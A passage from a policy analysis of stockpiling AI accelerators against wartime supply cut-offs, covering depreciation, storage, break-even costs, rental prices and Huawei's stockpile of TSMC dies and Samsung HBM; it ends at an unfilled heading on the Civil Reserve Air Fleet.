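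Energy efficiency matters more in war than in peacetime budgeting, because a site near the front may have only a megawatt of power. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit arithmetic per watt improves by 55 percent a year for the best GPU of each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives roughly 40 percent for AI hardware in general. At those rates, an accelerator stored for five years needs five to nine times as much electricity as a new one to do the same arithmetic. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that in peacetime a chip becomes nearly worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its work earns, but a government at war might run it anyway.

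How much a stockpile's age matters depends on what the chips are for. A model that finds vehicles in drone video today will run just as fast on the same hardware in five years. But a reserve meant to match a rival's frontier training has to grow as the rival's computing power grows. At the current growth rate of chip sales reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a stock equal to 1 percent of a year's sales would equal less than 0.1 percent of annual sales three years later.

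A cut-off would also change what counts as obsolete. If no newer accelerators were arriving, the old ones would have little to compete with.

### Shelf life and failures in use

Chips keep well in dry storage. In *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, a study for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, Madsen (2008) noted that the industry was recycling large numbers of chips only because they had spent two years on a shelf. Madsen examined three risks: metal contacts that no longer take solder, damage to the surface of the die, and moisture in the package that can turn to steam during soldering and crack it. Smith, Lange and colleagues extended the company's work to chips 10 to 20 years old in *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*. In its *Product shelf life FAQs*, Texas Instruments tells customers that long-stored chips are generally fine to use if they have stored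 and handled them properly.

An accelerator is more complicated than most of those chips because it combines large dies and stacks of memory with a circuit board, connectors and a cooling plate. Finished modules avoid the soldering risk because the factory has already soldered them, but their connectors can still corrode and their seals can dry out. Stocks of stored parts could be worth billions of dollars if engineers knew the risk of using them, according to *Development of Guidelines for Use of Electron (EEEE) Devices* (Strauss, 2014), a paper on a NASA-funded survey. A data center can take more chances than a spacecraft because technicians can replace an accelerator that fails. A sensible owner would still run each accelerator for a few weeks before storing it, to find early faults while the manufacturer can replace it, and then test a sample every year.

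Once the accelerators are running, failures become a bigger concern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on about 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 58.7 percent of them from GPU problems. That is about 246 GPU problems, or roughly 10 a year for every 100 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a newer Meta figure of 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server holds eight GPUs, faulty memory and faulty GPU compute together caused about three interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs.

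These rates are upper limits on permanent losses, since a restart clears many faults. The long service lives of some machines also suggest a low rate. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay keeps its GPUs busy 85 to 94 percent of the time for five or six years, then moves them to lighter work. The blogger Goedecke collects other examples, including Google's claim to have eight-year-old TPUs in constant use and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020. However, Warranty Week (2026) reports that Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17 to 0.90 percent of product sales during 2025, which may be an early sign that newer systems fail more often.

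A reserve that lost 3 percent of its accelerators a year would shrink by 6 percent over a two-year cut-off, and one that lost 10 percent a year would shrink by 19 percent. Some accelerators would also be out of service for repairs at any given time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPU servers in Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, were available 99.5 percent of the time. The team estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures, which is 700 to 2,800 spares for a reserve of 14,000 accelerators.

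### Power, cooling, spare parts and software

Stockpiled accelerators need a working data center before they can be used. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300s, so 14,000 would need about 30 megawatts, along with liquid cooling. A government could keep an empty data center ready, which would be expensive, or plan to replace older machines in an existing one. Replacement works only if the building's power and cooling suit the newer hardware.

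Buyers already pay for accelerators that are ready to use. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that in December 2026 Elon Musk asked providers to rent him GB300s for his Grok models, but only systems that were already online.

The spare parts have to cover the whole server. In Salpekar and colleagues' data, solid-state drives and network switches or cables caused almost 10 percent of interruptions, more than faulty GPU compute did. Power supplies, pumps and optical links fail too, and after a cut-off some might be as hard to buy as the accelerators.

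Stored accelerators can also lose software support. Nvidia's CUDA 13, the 2025 version of the software that most AI programs use to control its GPUs, dropped support for the V100, an accelerator from 2017. A V100 still works with older software, but engineers have to adapt newer programs to it and may get no more security fixes. New models may also use number formats that old chips lack. The H100, for example, can't handle 4-bit numbers directly, as the newer Blackwell chips can. A reserve therefore needs its own archive of drivers, firmware and compilers, as well as models that its staff have tested on the stored hardware.

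### The break-even value

Whether storage is worthwhile comes down to its yearly cost and the chance of needing the accelerators. Let P be the price of an accelerator, h the share of that price it costs to hold it for a year, and p the chance of a cut-off that year. The state pays h × P every year but gets the wartime benefit V only if the cut-off comes, so it breaks even when

V = h × P / p

Suppose a $40,000 accelerator loses 30 percent of its value in a year, the money tied up in it costs 5 percent, and storage costs 2 percent. Holding it for the year then costs 37 percent of its price, or $14,800. If the chance of a cut-off is 3 percent a year, V is $14,800 / 0.03, or about $490,000, more than 12 times the purchase price. V is the gain over the $28,000 that the accelerator would still have been worth in peacetime.

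Stockpiling oil is much easier to justify. At the same 5 percent cost of capital, plus 30 cents for storage, a $70 barrel costs $3.80 a year to hold. If the chance of a cut-off is 3 percent, the barrel has to provide about $127 of extra value during a cut-off to break even, which is less than twice its price.

The result for accelerators varies widely with the inputs:

| Change from the base case | Yearly holding cost | Value needed in war |
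|---|---|---|
| None | $14,800 | $493,000 |
| 1% chance of a cut-off | $14,800 | $1,480,000 |
| 10% chance of a cut-off | $14,800 | $148,000 |
| 40% lost value, the fast end of Epoch AI's range | $18,800 | $627,000 |
| 8% lost value, as for memory-bound work | $6,000 | $200,000 |
| No lost value | $2,800 | $93,000 |
| 10% cost of capital | $16,800 | $560,000 |
| 8% lost value and a 10% chance of a cut-off | $6,000 | $60,000 |

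The chance of a supply cut-off matters most, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 3 percent a year, there would be an 83 percent chance of going six years without a cut-off, and by then most owners would want to replace the stock.

The base case assumes that the state replaces its accelerators every year to keep the reserve up to date. If it kept the same ones for five years, the yearly cost would fall as they lost value, averaging about $8,200. This would lower the break-even value to about $274,000. The five-year figure is the better comparison for a reserve that only has to run existing models. A state that delays a purchase by a year gets about 49 percent more performance for its money, but risks being cut off before it buys.

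Spread over a two-year cut-off, $490,000 comes to $28 an hour. SemiAnalysis found that customers in early 2026 were competing to pay $14 an hour for Nvidia's B200 on Amazon's cloud. If war only doubled that price, storage would about break even, provided the government could not get accelerators that were already running more cheaply another way.

A government that feared losing a war over Taiwan for lack of computing might still consider a small reserve cheap insurance. Holding 14,000 accelerators would cost $207 million a year, and they would have to provide $6.9 billion of value in a war to justify that cost. Holding the 200,000 accelerators of a frontier training effort would cost about $3 billion a year, and they would have to provide about $99 billion of value. Each extra accelerator would also be worth less as the reserve grew, because commanders would give the first few thousand the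 most urgent work.

### What the rise in rental prices changes

Adding the rent an idle accelerator could have earned to the 37 percent would count the same cost twice. In an ordinary market, a year's rent, after paying for electricity, the building and the rest of the server, roughly covers the accelerator's loss of value and the cost of the capital tied up in it, so a planner can use either measure. If rents were much higher than that, more people would buy accelerators and rent them out, which would push rents back down.

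SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected rents to fall as Blackwell arrived. By mid-October 2026, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

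Used accelerators have held their value too. A resale index from Barkr, itself a reseller, rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118 in March 2026, after adjusting for the mix of models. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9 to 143 percent higher than if they had declined in a straight line over six years.

In a shortage, the cost of storing an accelerator should be measured by the rent its owner gives up. The break-even value drops to $93,000 if a stored accelerator loses no value, but that figure leaves out the high rent it could have earned. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 could bring in $24,000 a year. If running costs and idle hours took half of that, storing it would mean giving up $12,000 a year, compared with $9,100 for lost value and capital at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000. Adding 2 percent of the price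 for storage and dividing by 3 percent gives a break-even value of about $417,000 based on rent and $321,000 based on lost value and capital.

The same rents suggest that old accelerators would be valuable after a cut-off. In 2026 customers paid more for a three-year-old model even though deliveries were still growing fast, and they would probably pay much more if deliveries stopped. So the shortage raises both the cost and the likely benefit of holding a reserve.

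A reserve of accelerators that nobody renewed would end up among the oldest GPUs, whose rental prices have fallen even during a shortage. In the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı), the median advertised price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, or about 22 percent a year, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Contract rents for the B300 and GB300 also fell by 10 percent in November 2026, although Musk said large, well-connected blocks of GPUs were still getting more expensive.

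A government that wants a stockpile would do best to buy during a slump in demand. In 2026, every accelerator it stored would have been one that another buyer wanted to use immediately. CNAS makes this argument against exports to China, but it applies equally to a US stockpile.

### Finished accelerators or their parts?

Storing parts ties up less money than storing finished accelerators. If the components of a $40,000 accelerator cost a quarter of its price, as Nvidia's profit margins roughly suggest, the logic dies account for about $1,400. At the same annual rate of 37 percent, holding them costs about $520 a year. The real figure would be higher, because Nvidia is unlikely to sell its dies at cost.

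Dies also store well. Rochester Electronics keeps more than 10 billion of them in nitrogen, which it claims gives them an almost unlimited storage life. Rochester sells this storage, but its business depends on the dies working when customers need them. Storing dies is common enough to have an international standard, which Slovakia's standards office published as *Electronic components* (ÚNMS SR, 2017). The best-known die bank for accelerators is Huawei's reserve of foreign-made dies.

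| Stored item | How it ages | What the state still needs after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Lasts for years; loses value fast | Servers, power and cooling |
| Logic dies | Lasts for decades in nitrogen; the design becomes obsolete | HBM, packaging, then everything above |
| HBM | Lasts for years; fits only certain accelerators | Logic dies, packaging, then everything above |
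| Metals such as gallium | Hardly at all | Working fabs and every later step |
| Chemicals and gases | Weeks to months for some | Working fabs and every later step |

HBM is the most expensive component, so it would also cost the most to stockpile. Memory per dollar has improved slowly, which suggests that HBM would lose value more slowly than logic, but each generation of HBM fits only the accelerators designed for it. A government with a die bank would have to buy matching memory at the same time or have a reliable supplier. During the 2026 shortage, stockpiling HBM would have taken it directly from accelerator production.

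Metals are the manufacturing inputs most like oil, because they keep almost forever and any fab can use them. The light-sensitive chemicals that fabs spread on wafers usually expire within about a year, and liquid helium keeps for only weeks. A stock of inputs protects against a supplier that stops selling, as China might with gallium, but it doesn't help if the fabs are in the war zone.

A die bank is therefore the cheaper choice only for a country that can still get packaging and memory and can wait some months for the accelerators.

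### Who should hold the stock?

Companies could store accelerators themselves, but standard economic theory gives two reasons to expect them to store too few. A company ignores most of the harm that a shortage would do to the armed forces and the rest of the economy. It also expects the government to cap prices or seize stocks in an emergency. In the base case, a company that expected to keep only $100,000 of the wartime value would break even on storage only if the yearly chance of a cut-off reached 14.8 percent.

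A public stockpile can make this worse. If companies expect the government to sell cheaply in a crisis, they have less reason to hold stocks of their own, so each accelerator the government adds raises the national total by less than one.

The rules for releasing accelerators matter as much as the size of the reserve. If officials open it whenever prices rise, it may be empty when war comes, but overly strict rules could leave it unused in a real emergency. The Biden administration tapped the oil reserve in late 2021 because gasoline was expensive, and in 2026 AI companies would have had an equally strong case for opening an accelerator reserve. Accelerators have an advantage over oil because a government could lend them out in peacetime and take them back in working order.

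The Hoover Institution rejects stockpiling chips the way countries stockpile oil, because American industry uses too many kinds. It recommends further study of a smaller "smart" stockpile, which the government and industry might run together and which could also make the chip market more liquid, but it doesn't specify what the stockpile would contain. The objection about variety is much weaker for accelerators, since two Nvidia models, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79 percent of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025. Accelerators are hard to stockpile because the leading model changes quickly.

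Hoover also proposes a 25 percent tax credit for chip users that hold more than 45 days' supply. This could work well for carmakers, whose chips are cheap and change slowly. On a $40,000 accelerator, the credit would be $10,000, about two thirds of the cost of holding it for one year.

In The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, Nadaner and Gray, two former national security officials, propose a government reserve of up to a month's supply of the most commonly used chips, run by the Pentagon and available to civilian industry. They argue that a known reserve would help deter China, since cutting off chips would then do less immediate damage. If it did lower the chance of an attack, a stockpile would be valuable even if it were never used. But a month's supply of accelerators would have cost about $20 billion at the end of 2025, plus more than $7 billion a year to hold. Nadaner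 and Gray concede that the Pentagon has managed its stockpile of minerals poorly and that the federal reserve of protective equipment was nearly empty when Covid-19 began.

The most detailed plan leaves out accelerators, at least at first. In *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Newkirk (2025) proposes a reserve of simple chips, such as microcontrollers and power chips, made on nodes of 65 nm and above. These chips also come in incompatible designs; for example, a board designed for an 8-pin chip can't take one with 12 pins. Newkirk would have large buyers agree on standard designs and use them in a growing share of their products. The government would then commit to buying the standard chips every year for five years or more, which would fill the reserve and give manufacturers a reason to build capacity.

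Newkirk says this could fail if the features companies are supposed to give up turn out to affect performance, if different industries need different chips, or if subsidized Chinese producers undercut any new factory. But the chips suit storage much better than accelerators do because they are cheap and change slowly, and AI servers also need them. Newkirk expects the reserve to add more advanced parts later, including high-capacity memory.

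South Korea's plan comes closest to a national stock of accelerators. In February 2025 its acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced that the country would secure 10,000 high-performance GPUs within the year (Lim 2025, *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*). The country had about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2023, according to the news agency Yonhap. The government wanted the GPUs for a national AI computing center and planned to acquire them with private companies. It later chose three cloud companies, Naver, NHN and Kakao, to buy and run about 13,000 GPUs.

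South Korea meant to use the GPUs from the start, so despite the headline, they were not a stockpile like the oil reserve. Keeping a reserve of accelerators in use is probably better than storing it. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including the servers. At SemiAnalysis' figure for accelerators per megawatt, that is about $17,700 per accelerator. The estimates for running and storage may treat loss of value differently, but running an accelerator seems to cost only about $3,000 a year more than leaving it in a warehouse, and a running one can do work that covers its cost.

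## How long did Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts last?

Huawei has kept its Ascend accelerators in production largely with foreign parts that it can no longer legally buy. It stockpiled logic dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made mostly by Samsung, and was probably still building accelerators from them in 2026. The memory ran short first, after roughly two years.

### The dies from TSMC

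In 2020 Huawei was preparing to have TSMC make a 7 nm accelerator. The chip had a large market waiting because the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years. Then the first Trump administration tightened its restrictions on Huawei, which forced TSMC to stop supplying the company. Nvidia benefited, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

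Huawei regained access to TSMC's chip production by ordering through other companies. Epoch AI, in a 2026 assessment of Huawei's chips, identifies one as Sophgo and puts the purchases at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024. TechInsights and TSMC discovered the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei's proxies. In January 2025 the US government announced the Foundry Rule, which in effect lets TSMC make advanced chips only for designers on an approved list.

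Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts the number above 2.9 million. Both figures could be right, since the officials gave only a minimum. If Huawei paid $500 million for 2.9 million dies, each cost about $170.

### The warning about memory

In August 2024 Bloomberg reported a leaked US plan to restrict sales of advanced HBM to China. The government announced the rule on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. Huawei and its suppliers therefore had about four months to prepare before the announcement and another four weeks to trade after it.

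Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win much business from Western accelerator designers. Patel and colleagues estimate that it sold 11.4 million stacks directly to Chinese customers, 7 million of them in that final month. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to about 13 million. CSIS compares the leak to a government settling on "attacking without the surprise." Its industry sources thought Huawei had at least a year's supply.

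### Which part was scarcer?

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, joins two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The older 910B has one die and four stacks, so both models need four stacks per die. Packaging destroys some of these parts, and CSIS's sources said about 75 percent of 910Cs survived it.

| Stock | Quantity | 910Cs if packaging never failed | 910Cs at 75% packaging yield |
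|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, CSIS | 2 million or more | 1 million | 750,000 |
| TSMC dies, Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| HBM, all of China's stock | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |
| HBM, if Huawei got 80% | 10.4 million stacks | 1.3 million | 975,000 |

With 2.9 million dies, Huawei's stocks of dies and memory were close to balanced. Memory was scarcer if other Chinese designers took a fifth of it, as Epoch AI assumes, and dies were scarcer if Huawei got all the memory.

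In practice, memory ran short before dies did, because Huawei could also get dies from SMIC, China's largest foundry. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they projected that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's shipments that year to 805,000 Ascend chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Huawei had shipped 507,000 in 2024, most of them 910Bs.

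If a quarter of the accelerators failed in packaging, those two years of shipments would have used about 2.6 million dies, so TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of them. Huawei seems to have relied on them heavily. TechInsights took apart several 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC dies with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis also concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in 910Bs and 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the die stockpile to run out by about June 2026.

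### Running down the memory

Nobody outside Huawei knows how much HBM it had left at any point. Epoch AI starts from the 13 million stacks and subtracts what Huawei's known production would have used, assuming that 80 percent of accelerators survived packaging. Its inputs give the following account:

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stock before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
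| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 more 910Cs. Assuming a 70 percent share for Huawei would leave enough stacks for only 150,000, while assuming 90 percent would leave enough for 410,000.

Smuggling probably made the stockpile last longer. Two Samsung distributors allegedly sent HBM to China after the ban, attached to chips that did not work. Epoch AI treats the unusual jump in the distributors' revenue as HBM sales, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and estimates that the smuggled memory saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 accelerators. It calls this estimate highly speculative.

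Together, that is enough for 430,000 910Cs in 2026, or about eight months of production at the 2025 rate. Patel and colleagues started from the same 13 million stacks but expected the shortage to begin by the end of 2025. The stock therefore probably lasted until some time in 2026, but this estimate could easily be off by several months.

Huawei's accelerator prices rose in 2026, which is consistent with a stockpile that was running low. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). The price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 by September, according to CNews's *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026).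 The worldwide memory shortage also pushed these prices up, so they can't be used to determine how much of the stockpile was left.

### Replacing the dies

SMIC could take over from TSMC partly because Chinese companies had also stockpiled machines. In late 2024 SMIC was making about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month. It had enough lithography machines to make more, but it lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers. CSIS reports that two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools legally by telling the sellers they would make only older kinds of chips. They had too few customers to use all the tools, and by early 2025 they had sold SMIC the ones it needed for its main 7 nm plant. SMIC then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year.

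SMIC's yield was poor, at about 20 percent for the Ascend die according to CSIS's sources, or 16 fully working dies from the roughly 80 on each wafer. The Financial Times reported 40 percent, but CSIS suspects that this includes dies that work at reduced performance. Even at 20 percent, 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.8 million good dies a year, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Huawei would not get all of those wafers, because SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve other customers.

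Huawei then switched to smaller dies to suit the weaker foundry. The 910C's two dies measure about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950's about 400 mm². If defects land at random and 20 percent of the larger dies work, about 38 percent of the smaller ones would. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get more than 50 good dies from each wafer instead of 16. However, each finished accelerator has less silicon. By Epoch AI's measure, a 950 has about half the computing capacity of Nvidia's H100, while a 910C has about three quarters.

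### Replacing the memory

Huawei had a much harder time finding new memory. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. The table gives the memory source for each part of that total.

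| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM left from 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller firm XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half the total comes from the 950PR, which seems not to use HBM. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's specifications and from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input. Prefill needs more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating the answer does. By changing the product, Huawei avoided much of the fall in output that SemiAnalysis had forecast.

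Huawei's new designs couldn't use the stockpiled memory. Each stockpiled stack holds 16 gigabytes, while the 950DT needs four much faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes each. Huawei therefore had to keep making the 910C to use the old stacks. Chips that use this memory still account for more than a third of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

It is unclear how much HBM China can now make. Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026), a blog post, cites Morgan Stanley analysts who believe CXMT began mass production of HBM3E, a recent generation, in November 2026 with a yield of about 40 percent. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), from the same month, says CXMT's HBM3E is in risk production, an early run before a chipmaker has fully qualified the process, and that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Both may be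 describing the same production line. Huawei calls the memory in the 950DT its own but doesn't disclose who makes it.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator, so much of the increase during 2026 would reach customers only in 2027.

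### The gap to Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or about 6 percent at the edge of the confidence interval. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of what Nvidia would then produce. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's.

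Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

As Chinese memory production grows, the performance of each accelerator becomes a bigger problem for Huawei than the supply of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing capacity per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. SMIC's densest process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin generation, and without EUV machines SMIC will probably stay about that far behind through 2030.

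Huawei plans to double performance with each generation up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028, mostly by fitting more silicon into a package. In the longer term, it plans to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend to use it is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes that stacked layers will match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much finer process.

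Both layers of a stack have to work, which makes stacking difficult for large dies. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip has a 70 percent yield, so about half of its two-layer stacks would work. At the same defect density, only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei is starting with phones for this reason.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. That is far more than Huawei produces today, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. The calculation depends on guesses about an accelerator for which Huawei has published no specifications.

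Imports would help China sooner than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The US and Chinese governments had both approved some H200 sales by April 2026, but none had shipped because the two governments still disagreed about the conditions, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

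### Putting the accelerators to work

For a while China had more Ascends than it could use well. In early 2025 CSIS cited Chinese reporting that Ascends were the accelerators most likely to be underused, mainly because few models ran on them. When the AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

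By late 2026 DeepSeek was using Ascends for a large public service. On December 1 it released the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, and measurements from that afternoon's busiest period. According to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, the 950DT system generated 138 tokens a second for each request, compared with 239 on an unnamed rival that the industry takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* adds that at the same prices each Ascend brought in about 37 percent as much revenue per hour as the rival chip.

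Revenue at equal prices is a fair measure of how much work each accelerator did. The 950DT has at most about a quarter of the B200's peak arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth, so the 37 percent figure suggests that the software now works well, at least for this model. DeepSeek chose and published the figures itself, and they cover only the running of a finished model. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* notes that the same code supports Nvidia's accelerators, so DeepSeek hasn't abandoned Nvidia.

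The biggest Ascend site with a detailed public estimate is Huawei's own data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the power and the number of accelerators. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

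They estimate that Horinger holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. If all the dies came from TSMC, these accelerators would have used only about a tenth of the die bank, even counting dies lost in packaging. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and reached 81,000 only in August 2026, so parts Huawei bought in 2024 were probably still entering service almost two years later.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The weaker accelerators in China need more electricity for the same work, though electricity is not the main obstacle there. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that, with the same power, a Chinese data center would get about 40 percent as much computing as an American one with Nvidia's latest hardware.

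DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt campus in the same region, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. That would take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Would this work in a war?

Huawei's stock was small compared with Nvidia's output but large by military standards. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's HBM share and packaging yield, the whole memory stock would be enough for about a million 910Cs, equivalent to 790,000 H100s. Nvidia produces that much in less than two weeks. But the high estimate for Maven's busiest day was 14,000 H100s. Matching that with 910Cs would take about 49,000 dies and 200,000 stacks of HBM, less than 2 percent of what Huawei and its suppliers collected.

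The long warning let Huawei stockpile far more parts. Without the 7 million stacks that Samsung sold in the final month of buying, Huawei's 80 percent share would have been 4.8 million stacks instead of 10.4 million. After supplying the 910Bs, Huawei would have had enough left for about 330,000 910Cs, and the stock would have run out around mid-2025. A state that expects a sudden blockade can't count on a final month of buying, so it has to stockpile the parts beforehand.

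Huawei could also package its parts at home, which the United States still cannot do with the dies TSMC makes in Arizona. China has large packaging companies, and their factories were not under attack. Even so, a quarter of the 910Cs failed during packaging.

China was also far from completely cut off. Foreign toolmakers kept selling it many kinds of equipment, and CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still getting server CPUs and network switches from TSMC through shell companies in 2025. Other Chinese phone makers could legally buy TSMC chips, which left more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. Companies such as ByteDance could rent Nvidia's best accelerators in data centers abroad, so China's AI industry never had to depend on Huawei's stock alone.

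A war over Taiwan would close most of these routes at once. TSMC might have no chips to sell through intermediaries, and buyers worldwide would be competing for the remaining HBM. Some routes are already closing. Freedom Bunker cites analysts at Nomura, a Japanese bank, who say that a US rule of November 2026 ended both the renting of computing abroad and the use of foreign foundries. If the rule holds and Huawei's old HBM is gone, 2027 will be Huawei's first year of relying almost entirely on Chinese parts and whatever it can smuggle.

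## Could a government call on the accelerators that companies already run?

Huawei stockpiled foreign parts because it expected to lose the right to buy them. The US government has less need to stockpile, since American companies already run most of the world's accelerators and could lend it some in a war. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then, so the five companies owned roughly 14 million. The high estimate for running Maven's language models on the busiest day of the Iran war is 14,000 H100s, about a thousandth of that number.

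The estimate is based on records of who acquired chips from five designers, and it misses some owners. It also covers ownership rather than location. About 72 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States, which again comes to about 14 million H100-equivalents. These are not all the machines the five companies own, because those companies also have data centers abroad and some of the largest American sites belong to others, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave.

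Concentration makes chip production fragile, but it would simplify a call-up, because contracts with five American companies would cover most of the machines. Countries other than the United States and China have only about 18 percent of the capacity, some of it in buildings that those same companies own. China has comparatively little computing, but its government has a strong legal claim to it. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered mobilization.

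### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

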